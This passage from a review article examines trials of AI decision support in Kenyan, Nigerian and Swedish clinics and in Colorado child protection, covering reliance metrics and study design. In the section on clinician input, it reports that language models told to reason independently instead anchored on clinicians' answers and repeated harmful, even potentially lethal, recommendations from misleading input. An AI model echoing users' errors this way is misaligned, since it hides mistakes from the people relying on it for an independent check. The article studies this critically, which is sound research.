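Both workflows beat conventional resources by a statistically significant margin. Neither differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial found no complementarity. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

The trial had no separate group that used only conventional resources. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so that group's gain includes any improvement from looking at the case again. The AI-first group's gain is accurate only if the two groups were equally able at the start. Random assignment makes that likely but not certain, because the groups were small and the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five people instead of individuals.

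More importantly, nobody in the trial used an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the collaborative design because Goh and colleagues, using the same cases and marking scheme, found scores similar to theirs for both unaided clinicians and the model alone. This inference is reasonable, but the participants differed. In the earlier trial 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, and people with more experience of AI might have gained from an ordinary chatbot too. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the synthesis, since both groups could see one. A third group using the same model without the special instructions would have tested the design much better.

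### Does it matter who answers first?

The overall difference between the two workflows was 3 points, which could be due to chance. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored about 9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when clinicians see it before they finish their own assessment. That would raise scores in this trial because the model was better than the average clinician, but it would lower them if the model were worse.

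Among clinicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw it in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI-first workflow may also have made some answers worse, but nobody can count how many because those clinicians did not answer on their own first.

The order also affected how clinicians used the system. A third of the AI-second group (14 clinicians) never wrote anything to the model beyond the required case and answers, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading the model's analysis. Letting people question a tool is one of the aims of human-machine teaming, but it doesn't ensure that they will do so before they accept the tool's advice.

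### When the model follows the clinician

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before it considered the clinician's answers. The person running the sessions noticed signs that the model wasn't doing this. The researchers then checked 58 analyses, half from each workflow.

The researchers compared each of the model's analyses with the diagnoses that clinicians in the AI-second group had first proposed. The model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it was not given the clinician's answers, and 48% of the time when it was given them. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%. The model had anchored on the clinician's opinion, meaning that its answers moved closer to that opinion. The check covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers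 planned it after noticing the problem, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

Anchoring on the clinician's answer can make a tool less useful even if the clinician handles its advice perfectly. In the earlier invented set of 100 decisions, the tool was right and the clinician wrong in 20 cases. If the tool sees the clinician's answer and copies it in half of those cases, the highest possible number of right final decisions falls from 90 to 80. The clinician may also take the ten extra agreements as confirmation, although the tool has only repeated the clinician's mistakes.

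*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely in simulations without live clinicians. It used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's reasoning attached, though it was still instructed to do its own analysis.

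When the attached reasoning came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the model listed that diagnosis 20 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain was probably copying, which gives the expert no new information. When the researchers attached misleading reasoning that left out the right diagnosis, the model listed that diagnosis 5 points less often on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The second result matters more for clinicians who have missed the diagnosis, because they most need an independent opinion.

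Individual models varied widely around this average. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 30 points, while one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10 points when it answered without a reasoning stage, but only 2 to 4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

The misleading reasoning also included recommended next steps that could harm the patient, and clinicians graded these steps by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps in the worst category, those that could lead to death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues then ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all configurations, this cut the average share of worst-category steps that were repeated from 32% to 5%.

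A simpler safeguard would be to run the model on the case alone and give it the clinician's answers only afterwards. The clinician could still make a first judgment before seeing the advice, so the two initial opinions would be independent. This wouldn't work for the clinic's note-checker, which has to read what the clinician has written. It would work less well with hospital records, because earlier notes often reveal what other doctors suspect.

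### How well clinicians take advice

Independent advice helps only if clinicians accept it in the right cases. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six diagnostic experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. In each experiment, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. Most of the AI systems were simulated, and they were right in about 70% to 80% of cases.

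Advice raised average accuracy by 3.5 points in the pooled analysis (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the figure in the abstract is 2 points. The gains ranged from 1 point for knee scans to 9 for spinal X-rays, but the X-ray study had only seven participants and 12 images.

A separate research group found an even smaller gain. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant before and after seeing advice, and their accuracy rose by 1 point.

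The two reliance measures introduced earlier explain why. In 1,384 judgments, dermatologists were wrong at first and received correct advice, but they switched in only 139 (10%). In another 569, they were right at first and received wrong advice, and they kept their answer in 487 (86%). Advice corrected 139 errors and caused 82, a net gain of 57, or about 1% of the roughly 5,350 judgments (223 × 24). More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

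### How the reliance scores are built

Cabitza and colleagues describe each case with three digits, for the person's first judgment, the advice and the final decision, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The code 011 means that the person was wrong at first but followed correct advice, while 010 means that the person rejected it. When the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, 101 means that the person kept the right answer and 100 means that the person switched to a wrong one.

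They then calculate a single score for appropriate reliance, where N is the number of cases:

Appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

The arrows refer to changes in confidence. If the person and the tool are both right, the case counts only when the person becomes more confident. If both are wrong throughout, it counts only when the person becomes less confident.

The pooled score was 0.28, and no experiment scored above 0.39. A clinician who starts out right, sees correct advice and stays equally sure has made no mistake, but the case doesn't count as appropriate reliance. The pooled score therefore doesn't mean that clinicians handled 72% of the advice badly.

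In the earlier worked example, the score depends heavily on how confidence changes. The person made 12 good switches and held firm against wrong advice seven times. The person and the tool were both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. With these same decisions, the score would be 19/100, or 0.19, if confidence never changed, and 89/100, or 0.89, if it always changed in the appropriate direction. Cabitza and colleagues would class the first score as "insufficient" and the second as "excellent". Even a person who made all 20 good switches and held firm all 10 times would score only 0.30 if confidence never changed.

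A second paper from the same group, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), gives a different result from overlapping data. It reports a score of 0.51 across four studies, counting all the endoscopy work as one study. For the heart tracings it reports 0.52, while Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17. The difference may come from how confidence was treated, since Campagner and colleagues describe confidence ratings for the other three studies but not for the heart tracings. The claim that appropriate reliance stayed below half therefore depends on which paper one uses.

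Campagner and colleagues also compare the score with chance and find it slightly worse (−0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their model of chance assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same, so this result has the same weakness.

The finding that clinicians under-rely on advice is better supported, because it comes from cases where the clinician and the tool disagreed. Both papers compare how often clinicians rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. Across the four studies, Campagner and colleagues found a ratio of about 2 to 1, so clinicians accepted roughly a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. Clinicians accepted wrong advice about a fifth as often as they rejected it. The table gives these ratios as approximate percentages and adds the hotel-review experiment described earlier.

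| Study | Right advice accepted after a wrong first judgment | Wrong advice resisted after a right first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 10% | 86% |
| Campagner and colleagues, four diagnostic studies | About 33% | About 84% |
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | 30–39% | 69–72% |

Under-reliance still varied by task. Radiologists reading knee scans rejected correct advice about seven times as often as they accepted it, while surgeons reading spinal X-rays mostly accepted it. For the heart tracings and one of the endoscopy experiments, the confidence intervals in Cabitza and colleagues' paper are too wide to show that rejection was more common than acceptance.

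A high rejection rate can be reasonable. The radiologists were right 79% of the time without help, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time, so always using the AI's answer would have raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. To do better, they needed a way to tell when the AI was right.

### Showing the tool's accuracy or a similarity score

One way to help people choose is to tell them how accurate the tool is. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this with 94 participants recruited at German universities, who decided whether two photographs showed the same man. In three blocks of trials, software that was right about 93% of the time labelled each pair a match or a mismatch. The software was the same throughout, but the researchers told participants that its accuracy was 95% in one block,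 70% in another and unknown in the third. In a fourth block, participants worked without it.

Participants were most accurate when they didn't know the software's accuracy, but the differences between the three stated levels were small enough to be due to chance. Whether the label was right mattered far more, with accuracy about 19 points lower for wrong labels than for right ones. Participants given a wrong label also did worse than those given no label.

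The test of over-reliance was weak, because only 14 of the 192 pairs had a wrong label, and each participant saw three or four of those in each block. The experiment also tested a claim about average accuracy, which doesn't show which labels are wrong. The results are therefore not evidence against more specific warnings about where a tool tends to fail, which McDermott and colleagues recommend.

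A score for each case could be more helpful. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people sometimes saw the software's estimate of how similar the two faces were, shown as a percentage beside the label. Accuracy was 1.1 points higher when they saw the score, but the improvement came only from pairs that the software had labelled correctly. When the label was wrong, people did slightly worse with the score, though this could be chance.

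The similarity score could have helped participants spot the software's errors. The software called a pair a match if the similarity was at least 60%, and its wrong labels tended to have scores close to that cut-off. A 58% score beside the word "mismatch" was a reason to look again, but someone who doesn't know the cut-off can't tell that 58% is borderline. Participants instead became more certain of their answers when they saw scores. A designer might do better to replace scores near the cut-off with the word "borderline" or, as Kokje and colleagues suggest, to have the software pass uncertain cases to a person.

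They also tested whether it matters how rare mismatches are, since border officers rarely meet someone using another person's passport. When the share of mismatches fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but people became more inclined to answer "match". The blocks used different faces, so some may have been harder than others.

### Asking for a judgment before the advice

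Another design withholds the advice until the person has made a first judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a case before they rely on the AI, and reported that these features can reduce over-reliance. Kokje and colleagues cite this work as preliminary evidence that systems should ask for a first judgment, and call for studies in other fields to confirm it.

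Newer evidence from face matching is less encouraging. When researchers showed people the software's answer only after they had made a first decision, or only when they asked for it, overall accuracy did not change significantly, although patterns of reliance and confidence did. This could happen if showing the answer in these ways reduces one kind of error and increases another.

In the same set of 100 invented decisions, only the tool is right in 20 cases and only the person is right in 10. Suppose that asking for a first judgment raises the share of wrong advice that people resist from 50% to 70%, but lowers the share of right advice that they accept from 70% to 50%. They would make two more right decisions when the tool is wrong and four fewer when it is right. Asking for a first judgment would still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did more than twice as much harm as rejecting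 right advice.

The medical experiments fit this pattern. The clinicians studied by Campagner and colleagues and Küper and colleagues all gave a first judgment, and then mostly kept it. Kokje and colleagues' participants saw the label together with the faces, and their main problem was following wrong labels. But these studies also differed in task, tool and participants' expertise, and a dermatologist with 15 years' experience has more reason to trust her own judgment than a student comparing strangers' faces.

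Everett and colleagues provide a better comparison because they assigned the order at random, and their AI-first group made better decisions about diagnosis and next steps. But their trial doesn't show which order protects people better from wrong advice, because the model scored so highly on these cases. In the AI-second group, the model also received the clinicians' answers before it gave advice, so the order changed the advice as well as how the clinicians reacted to it.

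When clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, they get practice and the hospital can measure how much they rely on the AI. This may not add much time. In the trial, the AI-second group spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on a ward with dozens of alerts a day, even an extra minute for each could be too much.

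### What written cases and short sessions leave out

A written case, or vignette, gives the clinician the patient's history, examination findings and test results, whereas in practice much of the skill lies in deciding what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Language models may also do unusually well on vignettes because their training text contains many of them. The 85% that Everett and colleagues report therefore can't be used to predict how well clinicians would do with the same system on a ward.

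Vignettes can also make people look less useful than they are. The clinician and the model read the same text, so the clinician can't notice that the patient looks frightened or seems sicker than the blood tests suggest. Without such information, complementarity is harder to achieve.

Mistakes in these experiments had no consequences for patients. Kokje and colleagues think this may have made people more willing to agree with the AI, and they cite early evidence that incentives reduce over-reliance. But in a hospital, fear of blame could also make doctors more likely to agree with the AI, if they thought a mistake would be easier to defend when the software had recommended it. The accuracy scores also give all errors equal weight. In the dermatology study, calling a cancer benign counted the same as calling a harmless mole malignant.

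The sessions were short, and the participants knew they were expected to look at the advice. An hour is too little time to develop alert fatigue, lose a skill or learn where a tool tends to fail. Reliance can also change with experience. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, in which participants first completed a round where the AI was always right and they received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Months of good advice from a hospital tool could have the same effect, so clinicians who resist its wrong advice in the first hour might accept it later.

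## Field trials in clinics and screening programmes

In a field trial, clinicians use a tool with real patients for weeks or months, so researchers can study things that an hour of written cases can't show, such as the effect of coaching and whether patients recover. The trials below, in Kenya, Nigeria and Sweden, all compared AI support with no AI, so they test the design principles only indirectly. But the Kenyan clinics recorded how and why they redesigned their tool, and the Swedish trial changed how radiologists divided their work.

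### How Penda redesigned its note-checker

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult, the note-checker mentioned earlier, reviews what the clinical officer writes during the visit.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that in the tool's first version, launched in February 2024, a clinician who wanted advice clicked a button and chose which part of the case to ask about. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, which Korom and colleagues attribute to having to interrupt the visit to ask for help. A clinician who doesn't realise she has made a mistake also has little reason to ask.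 Even when clinicians did ask, they often didn't act on correct advice.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit in the background. Penda's staff tested it with clinicians and changed it repeatedly.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs whenever she finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another. In an early version of this design, closing a red alert also counted as moving to another field, so the tool would check a half-written note and raise another alert. Engineers found this loop in testing and removed it.

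Penda set the alert thresholds by giving the language model written instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert. The model also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to write far more detailed histories than they normally do, so Penda relaxed the rule for histories.

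The display changed too. The earliest design had only red pop-ups, and the final one has three signals:

- **Green** is a tick that means the tool has no concerns. Penda added it because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was on its way.
- **Yellow** is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up for serious concerns. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

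Some problems appeared only in daily use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its advice arrived too late to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which the design worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The software couldn't have detected the whoosh, and Njeri says she would have missed it without the alert.

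### The 2025 study and the effect of coaching

Penda studied the second version by randomly giving half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to it. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. Most errors therefore remained. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

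In the month before the main period began in March, Penda had trained clinicians but was not actively promoting the tool. Clinicians who could see the alerts resolved only slightly more of them that month than clinicians for whom the tool ran without showing them. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to encourage colleagues, offered individual coaching, and told clinicians how they ranked on the share of visits they "left in red". That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at about 40% among the others.

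| Reduction in errors with the tool | February, training only | March and April, active promotion |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The larger effects support the sociotechnical view that a tool's value depends on the organisation around it. But besides the promotion, the tool was faster by March, and clinicians had had a month to get used to it. Red alerts had also not appeared reliably in early February. In one case from that period, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. For diagnosis and treatment, the difference between the two periods could also be due to chance. Penda could have isolated the effect of promotion by coaching a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

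Ranking clinicians by visits left in red has the same weakness as a raw agreement rate, because following a wrong alert counts as much as following a correct one. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, but with a less reliable tool the same ranking would encourage clinicians to rely on it too much.

A clinician can also clear an alert by writing a fuller note without treating the patient any differently. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Since the physicians rated only the notes, some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. But they found fewer wrong prescriptions in the group with the tool, and better writing can't easily explain that difference.

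Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Patients did not report significantly better results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they were not feeling better, but only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12%).

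OpenAI had a stake in the result because AI Consult uses its GPT-4o model. The company funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Those physicians did not know which visits involved the tool, which protected the ratings from deliberate favouritism, but OpenAI still had influence over what the study measured and emphasised.

### The randomised trial

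A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI was not involved in its design or analysis, but had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

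The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each reported case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra failure.

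The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

An expert panel also reviewed 2,000 visits. It was more likely to approve of the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. But the trial found no improvement in several practices, including antibiotic use for fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure, and the referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed real improvements.

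The tool seemed to reduce spending on antibiotics by about 15 US cents per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents. That comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

The trial may have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool may already have learned from it. During that study, the share of visits that raised a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access to the tool, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign of learning. Clinicians in the trial's two groups also worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases.

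### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, while the adjusted odds were lower. The most likely reason is that the two groups saw different mixes of patients from the 16 clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Patients without the tool | Failures without the tool | Patients with the tool | Failures with the tool |
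|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 3,000 | 72 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic. But most of the patients with the tool come from clinic B, where treatment fails more often, so the combined failure rate is higher with the tool. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

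In the real trial, the mix of clinics differed greatly between patients with the tool and those without it. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. This could happen because the researchers randomised 103 clinicians rather than thousands of individual patients, so all of a clinician's patients, from wherever she worked, entered the same group. When Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool, although each was very uncertain.

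The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinicians, so a few with unusually many failures have less influence on the result. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is compatible with no effect. NPR's report of a "23% decrease in treatment failures" needs that context, since the number of failures was higher with the tool.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

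The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified.

These figures point to under-reliance. The panel rated 918 alerts as good, but clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts in total, which leaves at least 723 good alerts that they did not fully follow. They completely disregarded 232 alerts, of which at most 82 could have been less than good, so they disregarded at least 150 good ones. Clinicians could have over-relied on a red alert in at most 42 cases, the number that the panel rated unsafe or inappropriate.

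The severity of the under-reliance depends on whether partial compliance counts as acceptance. Clinicians accepted between 12% and 21% of the good alerts if only full compliance counts, and between 75% and 84% if partial compliance counts too. The lower range is not far from the 10% of correct advice that the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study accepted after a wrong first judgment. The panel often thought partial compliance wasn't enough. In at least 484 of the 716 responses it found unjustified, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

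Some of the clinicians may have had better reasons than the panel could see. In the earlier study, one clinician complained that the tool flagged injections as inappropriate even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others wanted it to account for which drugs were available locally. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being better than the clinician's own plan.

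Clinicians may also over-rely on the tool by treating a green tick as approval, and a review of red alerts wouldn't show this. In the earlier study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment.

Under-reliance may help explain why the trial found no clear benefit for patients. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues say uneven use may have weakened its effect. But even if clinicians had followed more alerts, patients' outcomes within two weeks might have changed little, because treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups.

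### A Nigerian study in which doctors saw the same patients

Both Penda studies relied heavily on experts who read the notes but never met the patients. If a clinician fails to ask about a symptom, the notes may look consistent and still describe the wrong illness. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

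A health worker with less training than a doctor examined each patient and drafted a plan, which she could revise after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and treated them. The doctor also rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 patients, but the researchers could use the doctors' ratings for only 450 because of an early error in the order of the plans.

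The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. They changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescription in 54%. But the doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced this by only about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine or instruction, but the health workers ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless.

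The advice had similarly mixed effects on laboratory testing for three common conditions. With advice, health workers ordered unnecessary malaria tests for 48% of patients instead of 52%. But the share who got unnecessary tests rose from 7% to 11% for urinary infections and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. The advice didn't significantly reduce the number of missed cases for any of the three conditions.

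Academic doctors who only read the notes rated the advice much more favourably than the treating doctors did. Abaluck and colleagues had them review the notes of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the treating doctors had seen serious problems in the original plan or a large change in the revised one. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the advice cut this by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the treating doctors saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be chance.

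This shows that ratings based on notes can make a tool look more useful than ratings by doctors who examined the patients do, so the improvements in the Penda ratings may overstate the improvement in care. The academics may still have been right, because much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics may have better understood the long-term risks.

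The Nigerian results also complicate the finding of under-reliance, because following more of the model's recommendations would not necessarily have helped. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that would bring their plan closer to the doctor's. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were roughly as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. These health workers needed a better way to choose among the recommendations, whereas Penda's clinicians might have gained simply by following more red alerts.

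The two studies used different standards, though. Penda's panel asked whether serious alerts were safe and appropriate, while Abaluck and colleagues asked whether all the advice moved a plan closer to a doctor's. The doctors weren't always right, and failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. The Nigerian tool was a prototype that commented on a finished draft, and the health workers knew that their plans wouldn't affect treatment. They might have chosen more carefully if the decisions had been real.

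### Sweden's trial of a new way to read mammograms

The MASAI trial in Sweden gave radiologists an AI tool and also changed who reads which mammogram. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second can see the first's assessment. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and nearly all the women screened are healthy.

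In the new workflow described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could always see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists read the image before turning the marks on. They were told to call back women in the top 1% for risk for more tests unless the software was obviously wrong.

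The risk score directs attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that also held in the trial, about one in 18 women in the top tenth of scores would have a cancer found at screening, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest.

The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the new workflow or to standard double reading. The table's detection figures come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and its workload figures come from Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women. The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find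 and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
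| Readings by radiologists, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The new workflow found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%. Most of that reduction comes from the reading rule. If one radiologist reads nine mammograms in ten and two read the tenth, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. The count doesn't show whether each reading took more or less time.

The effect on interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new workflow if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that the new workflow was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but did not show that it was better.

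The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have been growing slowly and would have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra cancers optimistically because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show whether finding them helped the women, because every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused harm.

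MASAI is closer to a test of joint optimisation than the African studies are, because it changed the division of work and the technology together. But it doesn't separate the effect of sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers from the effect of showing radiologists scores and marks. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the same AI support, would have shown how much the new division of work contributed. The trial also involved only 16 radiologists at one reading centre, so another centre might get different results.

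The new division of work could also affect training. As a sensible safeguard, only radiologists with more than two years' experience were allowed to read mammograms alone. If a whole screening programme adopted this rule, new radiologists would read only the riskiest tenth of mammograms and would need another way to learn what an ordinary one looks like.

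## Field trials in child protection and courts

Child-protection workers often don't learn whether they decided well, and a judge who keeps someone in jail can't see how that person would have behaved outside. Randomised trials of risk scores in these settings therefore need a way to judge whether a decision was good. Like the medical trials, they compare people who have a tool with people who don't.

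### How an agency decides which reports to investigate

American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and investigate roughly half of the reports. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how one large Colorado county chooses which reports to investigate. A hotline worker writes down what the caller alleges. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reads the report aloud, looks up the family's history and agrees on whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases. Some of the other families get an offer of voluntary help, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

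The team can make the mistake of leaving a child in danger or of sending an investigator to a family that doesn't need one, which can be intrusive and frightening.

The county's software predicts the chance that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The predicted chance is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The team could already see nearly all of that information, so the score only summarises it.

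The model uses neither race nor the new report. A child with no history can therefore have a low score even if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

### The Colorado trial

Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a group whose scores the team could see or a group whose scores it could not. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. After the team heard the report, the supervisor usually looked up each child's score, and the screen displayed the highest one most prominently. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

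Grimon and Mills measured the children's outcomes using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. These records don't depend on the agency's judgment. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
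|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

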